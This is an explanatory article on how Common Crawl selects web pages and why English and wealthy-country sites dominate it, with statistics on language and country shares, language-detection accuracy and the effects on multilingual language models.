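# Language and geographic skew in Common Crawl

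## How Common Crawl chooses pages and tries to reach more languages

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages that the Common Crawl Foundation, a small American nonprofit, has been collecting since 2008. Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded the organisation in 2007 to give researchers and small companies web data that only large search engines then held. The foundation adds a new release about once a month, and the archive now exceeds 10 pebibytes, according to Common Crawl's *About* page. Much of the text used to train today's large language models comes from it. English pages and sites from wealthy countries make up far more of the archive than their share of the world's population would suggest, partly because of what is on the web and partly because of how the foundation picks pages.

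A single crawl is large but far from the whole web. According to Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the July crawl, named CC-MAIN-2026-30 for its year and week, holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.2 million registered domains. A registered domain is the part of an address that an owner pays for, such as example.org, and it may contain many subdomains, such as news.example.org. The October crawl is about the same size, with 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. The July crawl averages about 64 pages per domain, but the pages are divided very unequally among domains.

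Model builders use the archive for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30, or 64 percent, had used Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Hardly anyone trains on the raw pages, which include menus, error messages, duplicates, pornography and hate speech. Some developers filter the pages themselves, but most use a dataset that someone else has filtered, such as Google's C4. Filtering changes the language mix again, often by keeping only English.

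### Finding addresses

The foundation has changed how it chooses pages over time. Its first crawler ranked them with PageRank, the measure Google made famous. From 2013 it relied on donated lists, mainly from the search engine blekko, which provided rankings for 140 million sites. The donations dwindled, and since 2017 the foundation has found and ranked addresses almost entirely by software. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by one of the foundation's engineers, gives the fullest account of the current method.

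Common Crawl starts with seeds, the web addresses from which its crawler follows links outward. Before each main crawl, a smaller side crawl begins at the homepages of about 40 million hosts and domains and runs nine rounds of fetching in a day, which yields roughly 1.5 billion new addresses. Links sampled from the previous main crawl add about 4 billion more, as do sitemaps, the files in which a site lists its own pages. All of these addresses go into a database called CrawlDB, which held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. For each address, it records a score and the date of the last attempt to fetch it.

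All of these routes depend on what the crawler has already found. The sampled links come from pages it already has, and the homepages belong to known domains. Nagel notes that the foundation always samples sitemaps for top-ranking domains but only sometimes for the rest. A site without inbound links is therefore very hard to find.

The crawler also misses sites whose inbound links are all on pages it can't access. Website owners can block it through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers that Common Crawl obeys. Facebook has long done so, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now do too. The foundation's crawl engineer told Baack that the crawler will never discover an address that people have posted only on Facebook or another platform that blocks it. Common Crawl could therefore miss many pages in languages whose speakers share links mainly on social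 media, though nobody seems to have estimated how many.

### Harmonic centrality and the page budget

CrawlDB holds many times more addresses than one crawl can take, so the foundation has to rank them. It does this chiefly by domain, with a score called harmonic centrality. For a domain v,

H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v), summed over all other domains u,

where d(u, v) is the smallest number of link steps that lead from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1 to the score, a domain two steps away adds 1/2, a domain three steps away adds 1/3, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing.

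If ten domains link directly to a hypothetical site and another 40 reach it in two steps, its score is 10 + 40/2 = 30. A hypothetical news site in a small language, with two domains at one step and four at two, would score 2 + 4/2 = 4. The calculation doesn't include readership, the quality of the writing, or the number of people who speak the language.

Now suppose that the first site adds a single link to the second. The first site is then one step away from the second, its ten direct neighbours are two steps away and the other 40 are three. If none of these domains overlap, the second site's score rises to 4 + 1 + 10/2 + 40/3, or about 23. A low score therefore comes more from being far from the well-linked part of the web than from having few links. Sites in a small community that link mostly to one another score low because they have few domains nearby and only long paths reach them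 from the rest of the web.

The procedure is also circular, because the foundation computes the scores from the links in three monthly crawls and uses them to steer the next three. A link counts only if the crawler has fetched the page it appears on. If the crawler has fetched few of a language's pages, the graph will be missing many of the links between that language's sites, and the sites those links point to will rank lower than they would in a complete graph.

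Rank then determines how many pages a domain may contribute. Under the 2022 limits that Nagel gives, a top domain could supply up to 35 million URLs from up to 500,000 subdomains. A domain ranked below 64 million, or one the crawler had never seen, could supply up to 1,000 URLs from up to six subdomains. The allowance fell on a logarithmic scale between those extremes.

These limits affect only sites with more pages than they allow. A limit of 1,000 pages doesn't affect a village association with 200, but it excludes nearly all of the 50,000 articles on a regional newspaper's site with a poor rank. It also excludes nearly all the pages of a local blogging service that gives each writer a subdomain.

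A place under the ceiling does not guarantee a visit from the crawler. The crawl engineer told Baack that the minimum score varies to fill the monthly quota, after an adjustment that favours addresses the crawler has not visited before or has not visited recently. Wikipedia is included in every crawl, while a low-scoring site may have a few pages in one crawl and none in the next. Common Crawl also knows of many more domains than it crawls. The link graph for May to July 2026 contains 118.0 million domains, while the July crawl has pages from 33.2 million. Some unknown part of the difference consists of spam, dead sites and sites that refuse the crawler.

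The foundation's director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk, which users would then have to filter out. In October 2017, for example, the crawler ran into a cluster of spam sites that filled 56 million pages, 1.5 percent of that crawl, and the foundation responded with limits on subdomains. It also prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank, which link spam distorts more. But the low ranks also include small-language sites, which a score based only on links can't distinguish from junk.

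### A crawler that requests English

*A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack's academic version of the Mozilla report, is the most detailed outside study of these choices. It draws on two interviews of about 40 minutes each with the director and the main crawl engineer in mid-2023, and on mailing-list threads, slides, the foundation's website and published interviews with Elbaz. The study found that multilingual sites tend to serve Common Crawl their English version because the foundation crawls from machines in the United States. It also found that automated selection by links makes content from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to enter the archive.

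The first claim is an engineer's account of how websites respond to the crawler, while the second is Baack's inference from how the ranking works. The inference is sound, and the arithmetic above supports it, but interviews and documents can establish only what the operators do and believe, not how many pages in Hausa or Quechua the method leaves out.

Location only partly explains the first finding, because Common Crawl has also configured its crawler, CCBot, to prefer English. A browser or crawler can send an Accept-Language line with each request, listing the languages the visitor prefers. According to Nagel, Common Crawl's line is "en-US,en;q=0.5", which puts American English first, gives any other English half weight, and lists no other language. This was still the setting in 2026. *REQUEST DETAILS*, a log on a third-party website, shows the same line in a CCBot request from 22 July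 2026, and so does a request that the software company Apify echoed back. Common Crawl warns that other crawlers sometimes pass themselves off as CCBot, so such logs would prove little alone, but they agree with the slides and with an undated release note in which Common Crawl announced that its crawler was again requesting English content.

Most sites evidently ignore the language setting. WonderProxy, a company that sells tools for checking websites from different countries, tested this in *Only 7.2% of the top 10,000 sites support Accept-Language*. Of the 9,515 popular sites it managed to query, 687 responded differently when the language line changed. The ranking behind the test is old, however, and popular sites of this sort tend to have the largest page budgets. Other sites choose a language by the visitor's location, which for the crawler is the foundation's data centre in Northern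 Virginia. The crawler can still reach the other versions of a page if they have their own addresses and links lead to them.

Nagel suggests speed as another possible cause. Sites hosted near the crawler respond sooner, which favours them. Fetching 100 kibibytes took about 0.6 seconds from Canadian addresses (.ca), 1.5 from Indonesian and Vietnamese ones, and 1.8 from Chinese ones. Speed does not follow a country's wealth very closely, since Argentine sites were faster than German ones and almost twice as fast as Japanese ones.

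An error also affected coverage from September 2022 to October 2023, when a faulty exclusion list kept certain domain endings out of some crawls, as Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* acknowledges. The list included Brazil's .com.br, South Africa's .co.za and Turkey's .com.tr, but also .co.uk and .com.au, so the error did not consistently favour English or rich countries. If a country has few pages in crawls from those thirteen months, the cause may be the exclusion list rather than anything about its websites.

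When Baack interviewed Common Crawl's staff, the crawl engineer named diversity of language and region as the first thing to address if time and resources allowed, and the director said AI developers had been asking for more languages. But the director also thought the foundation should not curate, because researchers measuring hate speech in a country need it left in the data, and anyone who wants it out can remove it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

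This is a good argument against deleting pages, since users can discard the ones they don't want. It does not apply to coverage, because users cannot recover pages that the crawler passed over at ingestion. Baack therefore rejects the idea that the present method is neutral, and recommended in February 2024 that communities help identify what the crawler should visit.

### Donated seeds

Later that year the foundation began something similar, the Web Languages Project. *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* (Common Crawl, 2024), which introduced the project, conceded that the foundation's data had "always been biased towards English content". Speakers of any language other than English can add websites they know to a public repository. The foundation adds the addresses to the seeds of its side crawl and hopes links from them will lead to more pages in the same language.

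Common Crawl had already seeded by language in August 2019, when its side crawl started partly from 3 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages, according to its *August 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019). Since software can identify a page's language only once it has the text, those addresses presumably came from earlier crawls. Volunteers, unlike that method, can name sites the crawler has never come across.

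Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the project had received 266 contributions from 67 people and had added over 4,700 addresses to the seed list. Forty-two language files still needed checking by a native speaker. These included Maori and Chokwe, but also Russian and Japanese, which already made up 6.1 and 5.2 percent of that month's crawl. The project accepts every language except English and does not single out underrepresented ones. The 4,700 addresses are very few compared with 40 million homepages, though the comparison somewhat understates their value because the crawler can follow links from each seed, and a single good directory could lead to hundreds of other sites.

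A more basic limit is that seeds help the crawler find sites but don't raise their ranking. A donated address is not an inbound link, so it adds nothing to H(v). A newly found domain starts with the smallest page budget and keeps it until other sites link to it, unless the foundation makes an exception, which it has not announced.

The largest donation, a list of 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world, came from researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Common Crawl describes what happened to the list in *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026). Ten native speakers had spent about four months reviewing the domains. Each rated 3,000 of them as high, medium or low quality, based on samples of 20 articles. They marked domains for discard if the pages were pornographic, hateful or not in Arabic. OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated the domains separately.

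The foundation first dropped every domain that the annotators had marked for discarding or as low quality, every domain that GPT-4o had rejected, and those for which the model had produced no list of themes, apparently because the sites were unreachable. That left 19,001 domains. The foundation then looked for these in its three most recent crawls, found 8,772 of them, and removed 801 on which its language software detected no Arabic, leaving 18,200 on the final list.

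The first cut was severe, and evidently unreliable for Arabic sites of middling quality. The annotators and GPT-4o agreed well at the extremes, but GPT-4o rejected 28.9 percent of the domains that the annotators had rated medium, a higher share than of those they had rated low (23.4 percent). The foundation said that it preferred to be cautious with seeds. Even so, it was curating by quality as it collected data, which its director had argued against three years earlier.

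The Qatari researchers had extracted the list from 80 earlier Common Crawl archives, so the crawler had already visited every domain on it at least once. The donation can therefore do little to help the crawler find new Arabic sites directly, though links from the listed sites may lead to some. It should mainly raise the priority of the listed sites, bringing the crawler back to those it had dropped.

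Of the 19,001 domains, 54 percent did not appear in the three latest crawls, but it is hard to say how many of them Common Crawl had dropped. Common Crawl (2026) explains in *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl* that the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, so some of the missing sites may not have been due for a visit. The foundation also matched exact host names, so a site that had moved from a www address to one without it would have counted as absent. The regional balance of the list is uncertain too, because the foundation could assign a country to only a quarter of the domains.

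Neither project has yet produced a measured result. The foundation says the Arabic seeds "should increase the amount of Arabic content" over time. For the Web Languages Project, it reports the number of contributions and addresses but not the number of pages gained. Skrenta (2026), in *Common Crawl Foundation*, the executive director's update for the second quarter of 2026, mentions continued work for overlooked languages but gives no figure.

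The foundation has already counted the pages and languages on the donated Arabic domains in its spring crawls, and it could easily run the same query on the crawls since July to look for a gain. A site's page count changes from month to month anyway, so to find out whether the seeds caused any gain, the foundation could seed a random half of the next donation and hold back the rest for a few months. For some of the languages that volunteers have worked on, however, even a large gain would not appear in the published counts, because CLD2, the software that has labelled the archive's pages by language since 2018, does not recognise Acehnese, Buginese, Chokwe, Cornish, Sardinian or Walloon.

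## What the language and country counts show, and how accurate they are

For every crawl, Common Crawl publishes a table showing each language's share of HTML pages. Each page counts once, under the first language that CLD2 returns for it. CLD2 can return up to three languages for a page, according to Common Crawl (2024), but the table doesn't count the second and third. It also leaves out PDFs and other formats, which make up about a tenth of the April 2026 crawl by the count in davanstrien's *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* (2026).

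Common Crawl counts each page once, regardless of its length, so a language's share of pages can be far from its share of words. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, pages that the language software labels as Latin make up 0.3 percent of the HTML documents but 4.3 percent of the tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. Common Crawl's percentages therefore don't show how much text each language could supply for training.

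### Languages

English was the primary language of 40.6 percent of pages in the July 2026 crawl (CC-MAIN-2026-30). *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) quotes that figure from the official table, along with 1.35 percent for Turkish, 0.70 for Persian and 0.65 for Arabic. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) quotes the shares of 30 languages in the March crawl (CC-MAIN-2026-12), including 41.1 percent for English, 5.98 for German, 5.72 for Japanese, 4.99 for Chinese, 4.66 for Spanish, 4.61 for French, 2.53 for Portuguese and 2.04 for Polish. Russian is not on that list, but its 6.1 percent share in September 2025 would put it second. Italian and Dutch are also missing, and they probably complete the ten languages behind English, since the .it and .nl domains alone hold 1.8 and 1.4 percent of pages.

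The last column below divides each language's share of pages by its speakers' share of the world's 8 billion people. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The speaker counts come from Burkert and colleagues and include second-language speakers.

| Language | Share of pages, March 2026 (%) | Speakers (millions) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1.15 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 | 8.2 |
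| Polish | 2.04 | 40 | 4.1 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 | 3.5 |
| English | 41.06 | 1,500 | 2.2 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 1,100 | 0.36 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 | 0.05 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | 13 | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 | 0.01 |

English ranks well below Czech and Icelandic in pages per speaker, though its ratio would be several times higher if the count included only native speakers. Some languages with many speakers also rank at the bottom. Tagalog has twice as many speakers as Polish but about one two-hundredth as many pages. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so a low ratio can also mean that people write in another language online.

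For some of the largest languages of South Asia and Africa, the shortfall is just as severe when only native speakers are counted. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a web page that software generated from the official table for the August crawl (CC-MAIN-2026-34), lists Gujarati at 0.0127 percent of pages and Amharic at 0.0046 percent. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.82 percent of the world's people, so the ratio of its page share to its population share is 0.016, or about one sixty-fourth. For Amharic, with 35 million native speakers, the ratio is one ninety-fifth. Icelandic has three times as many pages as Gujarati. The 1.7 billion figure in the title is less reliable than the page shares, because the software found sources for the speaker counts of only 7 of the 122 language codes below 0.1 percent.

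The figures for Hindi and Bengali come from older crawls. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of Indian web pages from crawls between 2013 and 2023, puts Hindi at about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) puts Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati together at about 0.5 percent. Subtracting Hindi's share leaves at most 0.3 percent for Bengali. Roy and Roy's *Structural Silence* (2026) counts about 242 million native Bengali speakers. They make up 3 percent of the world's population, so Bengali's share of Common Crawl is at most a tenth of its speakers' share of the population, and probably much less.

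### Countries

Common Crawl also counts pages by top-level domain and groups the country-code domains by continent. According to its yearly table, in the first crawls of 2026 European domains held 29.70 percent of pages, Asian domains 8.89 percent, South American domains 2.97 percent and African domains 0.61 percent, though Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Another 44.95 percent of pages were under .com and .net, which belong to no country.

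Individual countries show the same pattern. In Common Crawl's counts for March 2025 (CC-MAIN-2025-13), Nigeria's .ng had 1.59 million pages and Iceland's .is had 1.55 million. India's .in had 17.9 million, and Czechia's .cz had 28.3 million.

The crawl had few Nigerian pages because it included few .ng domains, not because it took few pages from each. It contained 16,798 .ng domains and 2.19 million .de domains, but about 95 pages per .ng domain and only 47 per .de domain. The small page budgets given to poorly ranked sites therefore seem to matter less, on average, than whether a site gets into the crawl at all. These counts don't show how much of the shortage comes from the crawler missing Nigerian sites and how much comes from fewer such sites existing.

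The mix has changed a great deal since 2009, when .com and .net held 80.38 percent of pages, Europe 4.75 and Africa 0.03, but the change has not been steady. Europe's share was 22.76 percent in 2012, 5.97 in 2013 and 21.49 in 2017. Poland's .pl fell from 1.79 percent in 2012 to 0.02 in 2013, then recovered to 0.99 by 2017. The foundation changed how it chose pages, switching to blekko's lists in 2013 and to harmonic centrality in 2017. These changes evidently altered Europe's share about fourfold, since the European web did not shrink by three quarters in a year.

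The faulty exclusion list of September 2022 to October 2023 left a similar mark. It blocked 23 endings such as .co.uk, according to Common Crawl, and the yearly shares of three of the countries affected show the dip:

| Country-code domain | 2021 (%) | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .uk | 2.38 | 1.75 | 0.77 | 2.09 |
| .br | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.41 |
| .au | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.05 |

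In 2023 each of the three had between a third and two fifths of its 2021 share. The shares of France and Germany, whose sites are mostly directly under .fr and .de, hardly changed. A training dataset that draws heavily on those months will have the same gap, but combining many years of crawls will largely fill it.

Domain endings are a weak indicator of where pages come from, although Common Crawl describes them as "a significant indicator" of whether a crawl leans towards certain countries or languages. The most common ending, .com, isn't tied to a country, and only 67.5 percent of the .com sites whose language W3Techs (2026) could identify were in English. Common Crawl found that only about 15 percent of the Arabic domains that researchers in Qatar donated as seeds had a country code, and some of those codes were misleading. Arabic sites use Montenegro's .me as an abbreviation for the Middle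 East and Tuvalu's .tv for television channels, and some sites under Poland's .pl may be Palestinian. If African sites use country codes as rarely, Africa's true share is several times 0.61 percent, which would still be far below its share of the world's population.

Dodge and colleagues used server locations instead of domain endings in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, the English dataset that Google made from a 2019 crawl. They located the servers hosting a sample of its pages, and about half were in the United States. India, with its many millions of English speakers, had less than 4 percent as many pages as the United States. The audit probably overstates how much of C4 Americans wrote, because a business in Pune may well rent space on an American server.

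### The accuracy of the language labels

All the language shares depend on CLD2's guesses. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, tested CLD2 and seven other detectors on 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, which more than eighty volunteers had labelled by hand. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. For Hausa, say, precision (P) is the proportion of lines labelled Hausa that really are Hausa, and recall (R) is the proportion of all Hausa lines that the detector finds. Then

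F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a test contains 100 Hausa lines and a detector labels 80 lines as Hausa, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues use. They average the scores across languages, giving each language equal weight.

CLD2 scored 79.3 on the 68 test languages it covers, and none of the other seven systems did better on the languages they cover. Its score on all 109 languages was lower, at 49.5, only because each of the 41 languages it doesn't cover counts as zero (68 × 79.3 ÷ 109 = 49.5). A page in one of those 41 languages will appear in Common Crawl's table under another language or under none.

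The test is probably easier than identifying languages in the crawl itself. Volunteers would have taken far too long to find Hausa or Quechua by reading random web pages, so existing detectors first picked out documents that seemed to be in each language. Text that no detector recognised had little chance of reaching a volunteer. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also removed short and noisy documents and filtered out most of the English lines that appeared among the other languages, which are one of the most common sources of confusion on the web. Even the volunteers sometimes labelled English website text such as "Related Articles" as Indonesian or Vietnamese. The test can be harder in one respect, because it consists of single lines, averaging 215 characters, while Common Crawl runs CLD2 on whole pages. Longer text is usually easier to identify, unless the page mixes languages.

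Errors matter most for languages with few pages. Common Crawl's announcement of the test, *CommonLID* (2026), includes an English reference with Nigerian names that a detector labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a French list of hotel-rating categories that was labelled as Maltese. Mistakes like the second hardly affect the French count, but they can greatly inflate the Maltese count, which is only 0.003 percent of pages. If CLD2 mistook one French page in 2,000 for Maltese, those pages would make up about three quarters of the Maltese total. For closely related languages, the label can depend on the script. A reply to García Romero (2023) in the mailing-list thread *Doubt about supported languages in CC* shows the detector labelling the same text as Bosnian in Latin script and as Serbian in Cyrillic.

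For bigger languages, the errors are too small to explain the gaps. CLD2 would have to miss more than 98 of every 100 Gujarati pages for Gujarati's true share to be in proportion to its number of speakers. Burkert and colleagues suspect that the table undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. They may be right, but if CLD2 missed half the pages in such a language, counting them would only double a share of 0.009 or 0.001 percent.

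### English on the web and in the crawl

Common Crawl's skew may reflect a skew in the web itself. Roy and Roy assume this when they write that Common Crawl indexes content in rough proportion to its presence online, and *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) uses its page counts as a proxy for how much of the web each language has. Checking this assumption requires an independent estimate of the web, and the two best-known estimates differ widely. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), from W3Techs, a company that surveys web technologies, put English on 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 20.08 percent of pages on the whole web and 21.77 percent on the million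 most visited sites.

| Language | Common Crawl, pages (%) | W3Techs, websites (%) | OBDILCI, pages on top million sites (%) | OBDILCI, pages on whole web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 49.5 | 21.77 | 20.08 |
| German | 5.98 | 5.9 | 6.93 | 2.15 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 4.9 | 2.93 | 2.23 |
| Chinese | 4.99 | 1.3 | 2.77 | 19.04 |
| Spanish | 4.66 | 6.0 | 6.36 | 7.70 |
| French | 4.61 | 4.5 | 6.38 | 3.42 |
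| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.6 | 1.60 | 3.65 |

W3Techs counts websites, so a five-page site counts as much as one with five million pages, and all the blogs on wordpress.com together count as one site. According to W3Techs' *Technologies Overview*, the survey covers many millions of "relevant" sites and excludes empty and duplicate ones. W3Techs judges relevance partly by links between sites.

OBDILCI's main objection, in *English@Web*, is that W3Techs assigns a single language to a site published in several, and OBDILCI believes that language is usually English. A company site in English and four other languages would then usually count as English, although only one of its five versions is in English. W3Techs does appear to assign one language per site, because its language shares add up to about 100 percent, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that totals depart from 100 percent when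 a site can use several technologies at once. Two of OBDILCI's other objections seem to rest on a misunderstanding. OBDILCI says W3Techs samples the million sites on Tranco, a public list of the most visited sites, and reads only their home pages. W3Techs says it uses Tranco only for reports on popular sites and usually visits a few inner pages as well.

Past changes in W3Techs' figures are another reason for caution. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows English falling from 63.6 percent in January 2022 to 49.4 percent four years later, while German nearly tripled, from 2.0 to 5.9 percent. Changes this large seem more likely to come from a new sample or new software than from a change in what people publish.

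OBDILCI's figure for the whole web comes from a model. In OBDILCI's experience, a language's share of content is hardly ever less than half or more than twice its share of internet users, and it dismisses W3Techs' figures for Chinese and Hindi as implausible because they fall outside that range. Whether people have web pages in proportion to their numbers is exactly what is in dispute here, so an estimate that leans on this rule can't help to decide it. Chinese shows how much depends on the method. Its share is 1.3 percent in W3Techs' survey and 19 percent in OBDILCI's model, and the web-data company Dataprovider puts it at roughly 10 percent of sites in *What languages does the web speak?*

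The figure for the top million sites deserves more weight, because OBDILCI measured it. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) reports the first run of a program that looks for all the languages a site offers. A third of the sites were multilingual, and the average across all sites was three language versions. At that average, 100 sites have about 300 versions. If OBDILCI counts every version equally and 22 percent are in English, about 65 of those 100 sites have an English version. A survey that counts most of those sites as English would get a figure close to W3Techs', so the two results may well be compatible.

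Common Crawl's 41 percent lies between them. Its shares for German, French and Arabic are close to W3Techs's, and Mortazavi and colleagues treat a similar match for Persian as independent confirmation. The two sources are not fully independent, however, because both are likely to miss sites that few others link to. Compared with OBDILCI's measurement, the crawl has nearly twice as much English and less than half as much Arabic. The difference in units explains some of this, because a site's English version often has more pages than its Arabic one and Common Crawl counts every page it fetches. The crawler's preference for English also contributes, though probably not much, because few sites respond to it. The swings in Europe's share between 2012 and 2017 are better evidence that the selection of pages affects the counts.

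Still, the web itself is heavily skewed. In OBDILCI's measurement, which gives English a much smaller share than W3Techs' survey does, Bengali has 0.33 percent of the pages on popular sites, about a ninth of its share of the world's native speakers. OBDILCI warns that lists of popular sites lean towards European languages, so Bengali may be better represented on the rest of the web, but a crawler following links is least likely to reach those less popular sites.

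## Effects on how well models handle different languages

The amount of training text in each language depends on both the crawl and how developers filter it. The filter for C4, Google's English dataset, discarded every page that language-detection software rated less than 99 percent likely to be English. A model trained only on C4 is exposed to other languages only through the small amount of text that the filter missed.

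Multilingual datasets keep languages other than English, but in very unequal amounts. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) introduced mC4, a multilingual counterpart to C4 that draws on 71 crawls and covers 101 languages. It holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 0.3 billion of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers. mC4's filtering seems to have changed the skew little. Gujarati makes up about 0.011 percent of mC4's pages, close to its 0.0127 percent share of the August 2026 crawl.

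Developers can correct part of the imbalance when they draw training text from a dataset. For mT5, the model they trained on mC4, Xue and colleagues set the probability of drawing a text in language L as

p(L) ∝ |L|^α,

where |L| is the amount of text in that language. With α = 1, the model would read languages in proportion to their size in the dataset, and with α = 0 it would read them all equally. They chose 0.3, with these results:

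| Language | Tokens in mC4 (billions) | Share of mC4's pages (%) | Share of mT5's training text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 | 46 | 5.67 |
| German | 347 | 6.0 | 3.05 |
| Hindi | 24 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Swahili | 1.0 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| Javanese | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.42 |
| Yoruba | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.20 |

The drawback of this boost is repetition. Over about a trillion tokens of training, mT5 went through the Javanese text roughly 14 times and the Yoruba text about 40 times, but covered only about 2 percent of the English. The boost still helped when Xue and colleagues tested whether a version of mT5 with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size, could tell if one sentence follows from another. Lowering α from 0.7 to 0.3 raised its accuracy in Swahili from 70.6 to 75.4 percent and lowered its accuracy in German by about one point.

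Repeating a text 40 times also repeats its errors, and mC4's smaller languages had many. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language collections in five datasets, three of them built from Common Crawl. In 15 samples no sentences were correct, and in 87 fewer than half were. mC4 did better than most of the datasets, with fewer than half the sentences correct in 9 of its 48 audited languages. On average across all 48, 16 percent of lines were in the wrong language and 11 percent were not language at all. Much of the Shona text was really Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

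These averages overstate the problem for mC4 as a whole, because the audit concentrated on the smallest collections. Weighted by size, 93 percent of mC4's sentences were correct. The errors were easy to miss because a random sample of the whole dataset comes mostly from languages with large collections, where the text is nearly perfect.

### Filters that adapt to each language

The datasets in that audit are old, and later ones are filtered more carefully. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 crawls from 2013 to April 2024. They set aside about 40 percent of documents as English, which a companion dataset covers, and adjusted the remaining processing steps to each language.

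One of these steps checks whether a page is in the language on its label. mC4 excludes every page for which the language detector's confidence was below 0.7. Penedo and colleagues instead set the cut-off for each language at one standard deviation below its median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. In their trials, cut-offs above 0.8 worked best for Arabic and Russian. A cut-off of around 0.3 worked best for Swahili, and it still removed almost two thirds of the pages labelled Swahili.

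They adapted the rules for text quality in a similar way. An average word length that is normal in German would be suspicious in Chinese, so they derived many of the limits from each language's own Wikipedia. Small languages closely related to a large one needed another check, because pages in the larger language sometimes made up over 90 percent of the smaller one's collection. For the worst affected languages, they kept mainly documents containing words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere.

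Penedo and colleagues tested the FineWeb2 dataset by training separate models of 1.46 billion parameters for each of 14 languages, on FineWeb2 and on competing datasets. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of the 14 languages. Within each language, the models had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens, so the gains came from the choice of text. In some languages, however, a dataset that specialists had built for that language alone produced better models than FineWeb2.

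The 14 languages did not include very small ones, which have too little text for such a test. Filtering can't make up for that shortage. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70 percent of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

### Crawl share and test scores

Models score worse in languages with little text in Common Crawl. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three other language models rated how much of the meaning survived. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of the March 2026 crawl was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. German's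 share is about 60,000 times Fijian's, so between those two languages the score falls by about 0.12 for each tenfold drop in share.

This design avoids a common weakness of multilingual tests, many of which are machine-translated from English and contain errors. Burkert and colleagues used the same English sentences for every language, and the judges compared English with English, so they did not need to know Quechua. However, the judges would not notice if a model produced poor Quechua that it could still translate back into the right English.

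Being related to English doesn't seem to explain the correlation, even though languages related to English tend to have more web pages and may be easier for a model that has read mostly English. The correlation was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages in the test and 0.84 among the other 19. Script is harder to rule out as an explanation, because languages in non-Latin scripts may gain less from English text, and CLD2 may also undercount their pages.

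Tokenization could also contribute to the low scores. The software that cuts text into tokens usually splits words of poorly represented languages into more pieces, so a model must process more tokens to read the same sentence. But developers often build this software from a sample of the training text, as Xue and colleagues did, so bad tokenization is itself partly a result of the skew.

The link can be loose for a single language. Maltese, for example, scored about 0.74 with only 0.003 percent of the crawl's pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that it benefits from professionally translated text because it is an official language of the European Union. CLD2 may also undercount Maltese pages. It finds less than a tenth as many Maltese pages as Icelandic ones, while mC4, which used a different detector, has slightly more Maltese pages than Icelandic ones.

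Text quality probably matters as well as quantity. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with the scores of an older translation model in 21 languages. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the amount of training text, 0.44 with the proportion of correct sentences, and 0.73 with the two multiplied together. With so few languages, the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance.

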